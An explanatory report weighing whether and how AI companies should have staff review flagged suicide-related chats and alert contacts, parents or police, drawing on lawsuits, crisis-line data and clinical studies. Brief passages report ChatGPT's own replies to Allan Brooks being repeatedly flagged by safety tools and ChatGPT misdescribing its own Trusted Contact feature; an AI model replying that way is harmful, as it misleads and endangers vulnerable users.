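Decades of research on predicting suicide have produced poor results. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance. Prediction had not improved over that time. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed statistical models, many of them built on medical records. The models often had good overall accuracy, but in most of those that predicted deaths, no more than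 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so.

The low figures largely reflect the base-rate problem again, because suicide is rare even among people at high risk. In the worked example, about 213 of every 1,000 people flagged would show explicit signs. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman's rate of three or four deaths per hundred people at high risk. If that rate held for these 213 people, between six and nine of them would die by suicide over the next couple of years, and far fewer would be in danger within the hour.

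A reviewer can have much more direct evidence of immediate risk than the statistical models had. Most of the studies used facts such as a diagnosis or a past attempt to predict events months or years later, whereas a reviewer may be reading a message from someone who says they have decided to die tonight. We don't know how well a trained reader can judge such messages from a chat log, and a company could find out only by learning what happened to the people afterwards.

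Nor does a reviewer have to predict a death to do some good, because someone in severe distress may benefit from help whether or not they would have attempted suicide. How sure the reviewer needs to be depends on what will follow. If *p* is the chance that a person needs the help, *B* is the benefit when they do and *H* is the harm when they don't, acting makes sense when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently *p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

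If the benefit of acting on a correct flag were nine times the harm of acting on a false one, a 10% chance that the flag was correct would be enough to justify acting. An extra supportive message in the chat does little harm, so a company can send one on weak evidence without a reviewer's approval. A police visit can do a great deal of harm, so it requires a much higher probability, which few flags reach.

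### Whether an hour is soon enough

Many people attempt suicide soon after deciding to. Simon, Swann and colleagues (2001), in *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters*, studied 153 people aged 13 to 34 in Houston who had survived nearly lethal attempts. About a quarter said less than five minutes had passed between deciding and acting, and roughly seven in ten said an hour or less. Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, asked 82 patients in an Austrian hospital how much time had passed between their first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt. Nearly half said ten minutes or less.

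On those figures, a review that took the full hour would come too late for most of the people who wrote at the moment they decided. The alert also has to reach someone who is awake and able to respond. OpenAI says only that it strives to finish reviews within an hour, and its announcement doesn't give the share that meet that target. An average review time would hide the worst delays. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case can read 12 an hour, so if 100 reviewers were on duty and 1,500 flags arrived in an hour, 300 flags would still be unreviewed when the hour ended.

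Both studies relied on survivors' memories of a chaotic time, and people who died may have taken longer to decide. People who stop to write to a chatbot about suicide may also differ from those who act within minutes. Zane Shamblin's last conversation lasted more than four hours, and the Raine family alleges that warning signs appeared over several months. In cases like these, a one-hour review is short if the software flags the conversation near its start. A company therefore gains more time by detecting danger on an earlier day than by cutting the review from 60 minutes to 30.

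### What happened at Facebook and in schools

In 2017 Facebook began using software to scan posts, comments and live videos for signs that someone was suicidal. Trained reviewers checked the most worrying ones. They could show the user support options or, if they thought the danger was immediate, contact local emergency services. In November 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that this work had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year.

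We can tell from that number that a company can run such a process on a very large scale, but not that the process saved lives. Natasha Singer of The New York Times reported in December 2018 that Facebook did not track the outcomes of its calls to the police, for privacy reasons, and had not disclosed exactly how reviewers decided when to call. Without the outcomes, nobody can tell how many of the 3,500 were in danger, or how many had a frightening visit from the police for no reason. Facebook did not offer the tool in the European Union, where data protection law is stricter. It could also rely on reports from friends who saw a worrying post, which a chatbot can't do because nobody else sees a private chat.

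Many American schools use similar software to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. At Gaggle, one of the largest suppliers, staff check the software's flags before alerting a school. Sharon Lurye of the Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle had alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. Many false alarms can therefore get past a human check, though these figures don't give an error rate for suicide because the alerts also covered violence, bullying and nudity.

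RAND researchers, led by Lynsay Ayer, interviewed school staff and others for a 2023 report on software that alerts schools to pupils at risk of suicide. They heard of pupils in danger whom adults would otherwise have missed, but found little research on whether the alerts were accurate or prevented suicides. Unlike AI companies, schools have counsellors who can talk to a pupil the same day. Even a false alarm can then end with a short conversation, though some have ended with discipline or arrest.

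### When nobody reads the flag, or somebody overrules it

The Raine family alleges that OpenAI's software detected their son Adam's crisis but that no action followed. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, the software scored every message between September 2024 and April 2025 and flagged 377 for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The last photograph Adam sent, hours before he died, showed his preparations but allegedly scored 0%. The family says that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

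If the figures are right, a reviewer who received only messages scored above 90% would have seen 23 of the 377 flagged messages. The growing number of flags was probably a clearer warning than any one message. To detect that growth, the software would have to count each person's flags over several weeks. The calculation is simple, but the company would have to keep a record of the flags. With that record, the software or a reviewer could also have assessed the last photograph in light of the earlier flags.

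The family alleges that OpenAI's systems produced these scores as the conversations happened, which OpenAI's records could confirm or refute. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was to blame for the death. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems like fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. So the software may have flagged the messages when nobody at the company had the job of reading them.

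A classifier can also scan the assistant's side of a conversation. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of Allan Brooks's chats and found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent him. Such flags could help when a user only hints at danger but the replies have clearly gone wrong. The company could also act on them without judging the user, by immediately correcting or replacing its own model's reply.

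In April 2026, a woman filed a lawsuit under the name Jane Doe. Her *Complaint* (2026), written by the law firm Edelson, alleges that a former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk her while he was losing touch with reality, and describes what happened after his account was flagged. The danger was mainly to other people, but the process was similar. On 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company upheld its decision the same day after what it called a careful review. The next day it told him the deactivation was a mistake and restored his account.

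Doe alleges that a human member of the safety team made that decision despite clear warnings. In November she reported him to OpenAI herself. Its support staff called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she heard nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies, including communicating bomb threats.

There is little evidence about the reviewer. Doe has not seen the chat logs and relies largely on emails that her former boyfriend copied to her. The email restoring his account came from "The OpenAI team" and doesn't show who made the decision or what they had read. Doe also alleges that the account contained a chat titled "Violence list expansion" when the reviewer restored it, but she knows of that title from a screenshot he sent about four weeks later, so the reviewer may have had no such chat to read.

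Her allegations still point to a weakness in human review. If four flags in five are false, reviewers spend most of their day clearing people and may come to expect an innocent explanation. A company could have a second person check a random sample of cleared cases, and require a written reason before anyone reverses a decision twice in two days. It could also give more weight to reports from people who know the user. An ex-partner may exaggerate or lie, but may also have seen things that no classifier can find in a chat.

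### Whether people hold back when staff may read

Human review means that a stranger may read what someone has told nobody else. A former reviewer, whom the Pulitzer Center article calls Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* reports that Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert, warned that human moderation of chats would raise privacy concerns. Stored records can also leak. In 2025, reporters from The Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked a school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about its monitoring software, and the district mistakenly sent them almost 3,500 unredacted documents about pupils.

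Therapists also break confidentiality in some cases. According to LAist in 2025, the law doesn't require all of them to report self-harm, but they must intervene when a client is at immediate risk. A therapist has a legal duty of care to the client and usually explains this exception to confidentiality at the first session. A chatbot user may not learn that staff can read the conversation until after writing something that triggers a flag.

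Review could make danger harder to see if people say less when they know that staff may read their chats. In a related study, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) had 562 California high school students listen to a recording of a doctor's appointment and imagine themselves as the patient. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 46.5% were willing to discuss sensitive matters such as sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% when the doctor did not mention it. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, about six in ten students agreed that they did not share their true thoughts online because someone might be monitoring them.

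Neither finding comes from adults in a suicidal crisis, and people don't always do what they say in surveys. But people often choose a chatbot because it feels private. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A reviewer might have made a difference, since nobody who could have helped her knew, but if she had expected one, she might not have told ChatGPT either.

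Even a small deterrent effect would matter. In the worked example, the classifier misses 150 of the 1,500 people with explicit signs. If one in ten of the 1,500 stopped writing openly because of the monitoring, the classifier would catch 1,215 instead of 1,350, and the assistant would also lose the chance to respond to the 150 who held back. An AI company could measure the effect by making the notice about human review more prominent for some users and comparing how many in each group go on to mention suicide. It should not keep the review secret to encourage people to talk, because they would be confiding under a false belief and many would stop once the first news report appeared.

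A company can review conversations and still limit the loss of privacy. It could remove names, record everyone who opens the file, and show reviewers only the flagged messages and a few around them until they ask for more. That protects the user, but the reviewer may be missing an earlier chat needed to understand the latest one.

### The ninth night from the reviewer's side

The man who lost his job would probably not trigger a flag on his first evening, when he writes that he can't see things getting better. A threshold low enough to catch that sentence would also flag a great many people having a bad week. A classifier would detect nothing in his question about the car and the dog unless it also scored the earlier chat.

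His message on the ninth night is explicit, so a good classifier should flag it within seconds. Under a process like OpenAI's, a reviewer would see the case only if he had signed up and named someone. He has hidden his job loss from his only close relative, so he may well not have done this, in which case the flag would lead to nothing outside the chat.

Suppose he did name someone, weeks earlier. The assistant tells him that the company may notify that person, and the case joins the queue at about five past one. If a reviewer opens it at a quarter to two, the company is still within its one-hour target. The reviewer reads his statement that he has decided to end his life, the assistant's question about whether he is safe, and then sees 40 minutes of silence. If the reviewer can also read the earlier chats, the job loss and the plan to give away the car and the dog provide much stronger grounds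 for concern than the classifier had. Otherwise, the reviewer has to decide based on one message from him.

The silence could mean that he fell asleep, and most people who write such a message will still be alive in the morning. But the reviewer can't message him to ask, because OpenAI's process only lets reviewers decide whether to send an alert. By then, he may have been alone for 45 minutes, and some people act within five minutes of deciding to end their lives.

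## Who should be alerted, and does alerting them help?

If the reviewer decides the man is in serious danger, the company still has to choose whom to tell. It could alert someone the user named in advance, a parent if the user is a teenager, or the emergency services. Users have the most say over an alert to someone they named and the least over a police visit, but only the emergency services are sure to be awake at that hour. Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot company's alerts to any of these recipients prevent suicide attempts, so most of the evidence comes from crisis lines, hospitals and universities.

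### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature requires both the user and the contact to agree. An adult with a personal ChatGPT account names one other adult in the settings and gives that person's email address and preferably a phone number. The person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. The feature stays off until they accept. The user can later choose someone else, and the contact can withdraw at any time.

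According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, staff will review a flagged conversation or notify the trusted contact only after ChatGPT has warned the user that an alert may follow.

The warning makes the process transparent and lets the user speak to the contact before the company does. It also gives someone who doesn't want to be stopped time to remove the contact. OpenAI does not explain whether doing so would cancel an alert already under review.

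If the reviewers also find the chat concerning, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. In its sample message, OpenAI names the user, says that they discussed suicide in a way that may be serious, and asks the contact to reach out. The message includes nothing else from the chat. It also tells contacts that the software may be wrong, that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe, and that they should call the emergency services or a crisis line if they are worried about immediate safety.

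This brevity protects the user's privacy and probably makes people more willing to enrol. But the contact can't tell from the message whether the user made a bleak remark or said they had decided to die tonight, so they don't know whether a phone call the next morning would be enough or they should go to the user immediately. OpenAI could let users choose, when they enrol, to have alerts include one line about urgency, which would reveal little more about the conversation.

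### Whether users know about it

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that the feature was still hard to find four months after its launch. ChatGPT had never mentioned it to the reporter, her editor or several other users they asked, and the sign-up process didn't mention it when a colleague opened a new account. When the reporter asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app. It described the feature correctly only after she insisted that it was OpenAI's.

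OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts. That is late to suggest it, because no alert can go out until the contact accepts an invitation. Although the invitation was not designed as an alert, one that arrives at one in the morning might worry a friend enough to call.

OpenAI also told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. It does not appear to have published how many people have enrolled, how many alerts it has sent or what happened to anyone afterwards.

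The University of Bristol, in England, had more success by asking everyone. From 2018 it asked students at registration whether it could contact a parent, guardian or friend if it had serious concerns about their wellbeing. More than nine in ten agreed in the first year, the BBC reported. Students may trust a university more than a software company, but Bristol's result suggests that asking people at sign-up would enrol far more of them than a settings page would. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency.

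There is some evidence that people want such a system. In the 2019 Student Academic Experience Survey, by the British organisations Advance HE and HEPI, about four in five students accepted that a university might contact their parents about a serious mental health problem, though most of them accepted this only in extreme circumstances. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention charity Now Matters Now, held focus groups in 2026 with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or attempts. Participants wanted to be able to name someone who should be alerted in advance of a crisis, while they were thinking clearly.

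The members of those groups already attended peer support, so they had learned that telling someone can help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, doubts that people who have never told anyone would respond to a chatbot's suggestion. Many believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. An opt-in alert may therefore miss the people who keep their suicidal thoughts most to themselves.

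### A contact who is unsafe, asleep or unprepared

People choose a contact when they are well, and the choice can go out of date. The person they named may since have become abusive, or may be the partner whose departure set off the crisis. An alert would then give private information to someone who might use it against them, for example in a dispute over children. OpenAI can't check for this, but it could ask users every few months whether they still want the same contact.

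OpenAI warns users that the contact may not be available and that they should not rely on the feature alone. Each account can have only one contact, which is a serious weakness at night. Suppose each contact has a 40% chance of seeing a message within an hour. If contacts sleep and check their phones independently, the chance that at least one sees it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, with two contacts and 78% with three. But more people would learn about the crisis, and each might assume that another was dealing with it. A product could instead ask the one contact to confirm that they have read the alert, and ring them if they don't.

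A contact who does wake up may panic, argue or promise to keep the secret. OpenAI links to advice on how to talk to the person, and recommends that users discuss the role with their contact before sending the invitation. That discussion may be the most useful part of enrolling, because they can agree on what would help, who else to call and whether to involve the police.

They need to discuss the police in particular. A brother who lives 200 miles away and gets no answer to his calls will probably follow the advice in the alert and ring the emergency services. Officers could then come to the home of someone who chose Trusted Contact to keep the police away.

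### Alerts to parents

A parent usually lives with the teenager and can knock on the bedroom door or put dangerous items out of reach. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, parental alerts are on by default once a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Trained reviewers can alert the parent to a serious concern about self-harm or to signs of disordered eating. OpenAI may also notify the parent if it closes the teenager's account over conversations about violence. As with Trusted Contact, the parent gets a brief description of the concern but no transcript.

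Teenagers have less choice than adults about who receives the alert. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) raised the idea of letting teenagers name an emergency contact with parental oversight, but Trusted Contact is still only for adults. An aunt or a family friend would be a safer choice for a teenager with a violent father, or for one whose parents would throw them out for being gay. A teenager can unlink their account from a parent's at any time, but OpenAI then notifies the parent. That notice may start a useful conversation in a caring home, but it may endanger a teenager in an abusive one.

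Many families will get no alerts. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, teenagers whose parents have not linked accounts still get the version for their age group, but nobody receives notifications about them. The alerts also stop when OpenAI moves the teenager to an adult account at 18. After that, a parent will not be alerted to a crisis unless the new adult has set up Trusted Contact.

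Parents may not realise how much the alerts miss. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Futurism that parents who believe OpenAI's announcements will expect the chatbot to tell them if their child is in trouble (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). His organisation's tests triggered only two alerts across 450 prompts, Tech Times UK reported, but OpenAI disputes this result. A parent who is counting on an alert may assume that no alert means their child is fine, and ask fewer questions.

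OpenAI argues that raising a false alarm is better than staying silent when a teenager may be in danger. That is reasonable if a false alarm leads to an awkward talk, but much less so if the teenager is punished. OpenAI can't tell which kind of home the teenager lives in.

### When a company calls the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, but it kept the option of referring users who posed an imminent threat to others. The following month it signalled a possible change for younger users. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users* reports that critics asked how accurately the company could identify and locate people at risk. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* said the company was still working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and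 it could not reach a parent. OpenAI's current help page tells parents to call emergency services themselves.

The policy for adults does not appear to have changed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) states that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. For people at risk of suicide, it lists crisis resources, encouragement to seek help, alerts to parents and the Trusted Contact feature, which OpenAI launched the next month.

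The principled reason for this difference is that a stranger whom a user plans to attack has not agreed to any risk, and the user's privacy is a poor reason to leave that person in danger. When users endanger only themselves, their wishes count for more. But a suicidal crisis can distort a person's judgement for a few hours, and many people would later be glad that someone had overruled them.

### How often crisis lines use active rescue

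According to the 988 Lifeline, fewer than 2% of its contacts lead to a call to the emergency services. The line received more than 10 million contacts in its first two years, so that could mean up to 200,000 such calls.

*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) covers 491 calls to the line that preceded 988, in which counsellors at eight centres had judged the caller to be at imminent risk. The counsellors got the caller to help with staying safe in 76.4% of these calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 24.6%.

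So even when a counsellor believed that someone might die within hours, talking usually made a forced rescue unnecessary. OpenAI's reviewers can't talk to the user, so if the company let them call the police, they would have to do so in many cases that a counsellor could have resolved by phone. A company that wants to use active rescue responsibly would first need trained people who can join the conversation. In *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, an NPR broadcast (Chatterjee, 2026), Wilcox similarly says she would like a 988 counsellor to step in as soon as a user starts talking about suicide.

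Rescue can save people who go on to live for decades. Seiden (1978), in *Where Are They Now?*, traced 515 people whom others had physically stopped from attempting suicide at one public place in California. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. The study had no comparison group, and some people might have changed their minds without help, but it is strong evidence against the belief that someone who is stopped will keep trying until they die.

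People who have been through forced care give mixed accounts of it. *Outcomes of Involuntary Hospital Admission* (Katsakou and Priebe, 2006) reviewed studies that asked patients to look back on their admission. Across those studies, between 33% and 81% of patients thought the admission justified or the treatment beneficial. Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been hospitalized against their will. Most said the experience had damaged their trust, and some had since hidden suicidal feelings from the clinicians treating them. They were not a random sample, but their accounts suggest that forced care that gets someone through one crisis can make the next one harder to detect.

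### What happens to borderline patients

Comparing the suicide rates of detained patients and other patients can't show whether involuntary hospital care prevents suicide. Doctors detain the patients they consider most at risk, so those patients would die by suicide at a higher rate even if the care helped them.

Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, found a way around this problem with records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone arrives for an emergency psychiatric evaluation there, the doctor on duty decides whether to keep them in hospital. Some doctors detain more people than others, and which doctor a patient sees is close to chance. The patients of strict and lenient doctors should therefore be alike on average, except that more of the strict doctors' patients end up in hospital. If their later outcomes differ, hospital care is the likely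 cause:

effect on borderline patients = difference in outcome rates ÷ difference in hospitalisation rates

Suppose strict doctors detain 80% of their patients and lenient doctors detain 60%. Suppose also that 1.2% of the strict doctors' patients later die, compared with 1.0% of the lenient doctors' patients. These numbers are invented. The extra deaths, 0.2% of patients, must come from the 20% whose detention depended on the doctor. For that group, detention in hospital raised the risk of death by 0.2 ÷ 20%, or one percentage point.

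Emanuel and colleagues found that, in borderline cases, hospital care more than doubled patients' risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the three months after the evaluation. It also nearly doubled their chance of being charged with a violent crime. The researchers found signs that hospital stays disrupted people's housing and earnings, which may explain part of the harm.

The method assumes that strict and lenient doctors do not differ in other ways that affect patients, such as how well they arrange later care. It also assumes that a strict doctor would detain any patient whom a lenient doctor would detain.

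Even if these assumptions hold, the result applies only to people about whom doctors would disagree, not to those whom every doctor would keep in hospital, who may benefit a great deal. It comes from one county and combines suicides with overdoses, many of which are accidents. Everyone in the study had already reached an evaluation, so the study doesn't measure the effect of any police visit that brought them there.

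The finding still matters for chatbot companies, because a reviewer who sends the police based on a few messages will send them to many people whose cases are borderline. Some of those people will then see a doctor who detains them.

### What Sophie Rottenberg told only ChatGPT

Sophie Rottenberg told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. She was living with her parents when she died by suicide in February 2025. They knew that she was anxious and depressed, and had helped her find a therapist. According to NPR, her best friend searched Rottenberg's laptop months after her death and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations in which ChatGPT played a therapist called Harry.

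The case for an alert is unusually strong here. ChatGPT urged her to see a professional and to call 988, but it isn't known whether she called. Her parents were in the same house and already trying to help. If someone had told them how serious things were, they could have stayed with her and spoken to the therapist, who could have asked her about it directly. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, doesn't believe ChatGPT caused the death. She told Chatterjee that without it, more of her daughter's distress would probably have come out in her relationships with real people, and her daughter might be alive.

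But Rottenberg hid her thoughts from her therapist, who had a duty to act. In an August 2025 essay for The New York Times, Reiley suggested that her daughter may have held back because she feared being sent to hospital, whereas talking to a chatbot had fewer consequences. If telling ChatGPT had carried the same risk, she might have told it nothing either. Trusted Contact would probably not have helped, because she would have had to sign up for it, and she was also hiding her thoughts from the people she was most likely to name.

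The two arguments can be weighed against each other. Let *a* be the chance that an assistant's own replies help someone who confides in it, *b* the extra chance that an alert helps them, and *d* the share of people who stop confiding because they know about the alerts. Alerts do more good than harm overall when

*d* < *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If replies help five people in 100 and alerts would help another five, alerts are worthwhile as long as they cause fewer than half of users to fall silent. If replies help nine and alerts only one more, the limit is one in ten. Nobody has measured how many people chatbot replies help, how many more alerts would help, or how many users would fall silent. The people who fall silent may also be those an alert would have helped most, which would lower the limit.

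An opt-in system largely avoids this problem, because people who dislike the idea don't enrol and can keep talking. It also can't reach those people through anyone else. A mandatory system might have alerted Rottenberg's parents, but only if she had kept writing.

### The duty to protect

Therapists' duty to protect people their patients might harm goes back to a 1969 killing in California. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months after he told the psychologist. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care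 to protect the intended victim. Most US states now require or allow therapists to act on threats of violence by patients.

*Tarasoff* concerns danger to other people, and courts have treated suicide differently. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court held that *Tarasoff* did not require a psychiatrist to warn parents that their daughter might kill herself, partly because doing so would damage confidentiality. Psychiatrists must still treat suicidal patients with ordinary professional care, which can include steps to keep them safe. OpenAI's policy on involving the police makes a similar distinction between harm to others and harm to oneself.

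Later cases asked whether people who are not therapists have a duty to act:

- In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that pastors who counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional.
- In *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), Maryland's highest court held that school counsellors who learned of a pupil's suicidal statements had to make reasonable efforts to prevent the suicide, which could include warning a parent.
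- In *Nguyen v. MIT* (2018), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a university has a duty when it actually knows of a student's recent attempt or stated plan. If the student refuses care, reasonable steps can include telling the student's emergency contact. The court found that MIT had not breached this duty.

Like the church, a chatbot company has no licence to treat anyone, but like the university, it has a continuing relationship with the person, written records and sometimes the name of an emergency contact. Saltz and Leibowicz ask whether AI should breach confidentiality when someone is at imminent risk, as clinicians do, but they do not answer the question.

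Those who favour a legal duty can point out that companies offer products people confide in, and already scan the conversations. If a company's software has identified a user who plans to die tonight, messaging a contact the user has named costs the company almost nothing. Without a legal duty, the company can also stop sending alerts whenever they become expensive or unpopular.

The main objection is that a therapist knows the patient and a company usually doesn't. A company that feared a lawsuit over every missed case would send alerts on very weak evidence, and many of them would be false alarms. A duty that depends on actual knowledge, like the one in *Nguyen*, might instead encourage companies to stop scanning so that they know less. Lawmakers would then have to require scanning as well.

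Some evidence also suggests that such duties can backfire. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared US states before and after they adopted laws on dangerous patients, and found that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped telling therapists about violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The states that adopted these laws may have differed in ways the comparison missed, and the study concerned homicide. But people fear the same mechanism in cases like Rottenberg's.

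Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, in an early ruling on chatbots, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including claims that the product's design was defective. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and did not have to decide whether the company should have alerted Setzer's parents. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no trial.

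Zane Shamblin's parents want a court to make OpenAI alert emergency contacts when users express suicidal thoughts, according to CNN. That is much broader than the duty in *Nguyen*, which applies only after a recent attempt or a stated plan. Many people have passing thoughts of suicide they don't intend to act on, and if the rule covered all of them, users would learn not to mention such thoughts. A narrower duty would be easier to defend. The company would ask every adult user whether they want to name a contact, and would alert that person promptly when a trained reviewer finds a stated plan.

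### Three alerts on the ninth night

OpenAI would not call the police about the man who lost his job. A company that did would have an email address and a rough location to give them, and officers would need his internet provider to match his connection to a street address. If they reached him by three o'clock and he had hurt himself, they might save his life. If he had only fallen asleep, he would wake to officers at the door and might be taken to hospital, where a doctor would have to decide whether to keep him. He could easily be a borderline case, because he has no recorded history of attempts and his plan is known only from one message.

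He is too old for a parental alert. If he were 16 and had linked his account to his mother's, her phone would buzz down the hall at about ten to two, and she could be with him within a minute of waking. An adult who lives alone has nobody that close. The company can't alert his brother on its own initiative either, because the chats mention him but don't include his number.

Suppose he had named his brother as his trusted contact before he lost the job. The reviewer sends the alert at ten to two, but the brother's phone is on silent and he doesn't read it until half past six. He learns that suicide came up in a conversation, but nothing about the job, the car or the dog. He may be too late. If he isn't, he can do things that neither a chatbot nor a police officer can, such as driving over, lending money for the rent and coming back the next evening.

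## Does human follow-up after a crisis prevent suicide attempts?

Some hospitals and crisis lines routinely check on people after a crisis, as a brother might do informally by coming back the next evening and again at the weekend. An assistant confined to one conversation can't do this, and how much a person loses as a result depends on whether follow-up works. Researchers have studied this for about fifty years, mostly with people who had just been to hospital because they were suicidal.

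### Why the first weeks are dangerous

Repeat attempts tend to come soon after the first. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* (Howe, Andreasen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 26% of repeat attempts happened within a month of leaving hospital, 41% within three months and 73% within a year. The first month therefore had about seven times as many repeat attempts as an average month from the fourth to the twelfth. These are percentages of repeat attempts, not of patients, many of whom never make another attempt.

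Someone who leaves hospital usually goes home to the same debts, illness or empty flat, and often has little professional help at first. Foster, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*, note that the first outpatient appointment may be several weeks away. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents With Suicidal Thoughts* cites studies in which 42% of adolescents who had attempted suicide missed their first appointment after hospital, and 25% never attended any.

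### Safety plans with telephone calls

The best-known study of follow-up, published by Stanley and colleagues in 2018, took place in nine emergency departments for US military veterans. At five of them, staff wrote a safety plan with each suicidal patient who was well enough to go home. They then phoned the patient at least twice to ask about suicidal thoughts, revise the plan and encourage treatment. The other four gave usual care.

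Over the next six months, medical records showed suicidal behaviour in 36 of the 1,186 patients who had the plan and calls (3.0%), and in 24 of the 454 who had usual care (5.3%). Stanley and colleagues reported this as 45% fewer suicidal behaviours. Patients who had the plan and calls also had about twice the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental health appointment.

This study compared cohorts, as O'Connor, Smillie and colleagues (2022) describe it in *SAFETEL*. Foster and colleagues call it a landmark randomised trial, but nobody randomly assigned the patients or the hospitals. If the five hospitals also had better local clinics, for example, those clinics might account for some of the difference.

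The absolute benefit is easier to judge than "45% fewer":

5.29% − 3.03% = 2.26 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.0226 ≈ 44

If the plan and calls caused the whole difference, they prevented suicidal behaviour in one of every 44 patients who were followed up. Only 60 patients in the study showed suicidal behaviour, so the true figure could be anywhere from about one in 29 to about one in 400. Even so, one in 44 would be a good result for a written plan and a few telephone calls.

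Nuij and colleagues combined this study with five others in a 2021 meta-analysis of 3,536 patients. People who made a safety plan had a 43% lower risk of suicidal behaviour than those who received usual care (relative risk 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80). The three studies that measured suicidal thoughts showed no clear effect on them.

The evidence behind the 0.57 is weaker than the narrow interval suggests. Four of the six studies had a high risk of bias, and Nuij and colleagues found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. House (2022), in *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*, called their conclusion "too sanguine" and objected that not all the studies clearly defined suicidal behaviour. In most of the studies, a professional stayed in touch after writing the plan, so the meta-analysis doesn't show the effect of a plan alone.

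### Two studies in eight emergency departments

*Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017) describes ED-SAFE, a study that followed 1,376 suicidal patients at eight American emergency departments. The departments first gave their usual care, then screened every patient for suicide risk, and finally added a safety plan and telephone calls. Each patient could receive up to seven calls over a year, and someone close to the patient up to four.

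Screening alone identified more people at risk but did not reduce suicide attempts, according to SPRC's *Preventing Suicide in the Emergency Department*. After the hospitals added a safety plan and follow-up calls, patients were 20% less likely to attempt suicide than those who received usual care, and they made 30% fewer attempts in total, Brown University (2017) reported. Companies that invest in detecting suicidal users without improving what happens next may therefore fail to prevent attempts.

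A later study, ED-SAFE 2, tested whether the hospitals could do better if coaches helped their own staff to screen more patients and write safety plans with them. The share of patients who died by suicide or needed urgent care for suicidal thoughts or behaviour within six months was 21.0% before these changes, 22.0% while staff were introducing them and 15.3% once they were established.

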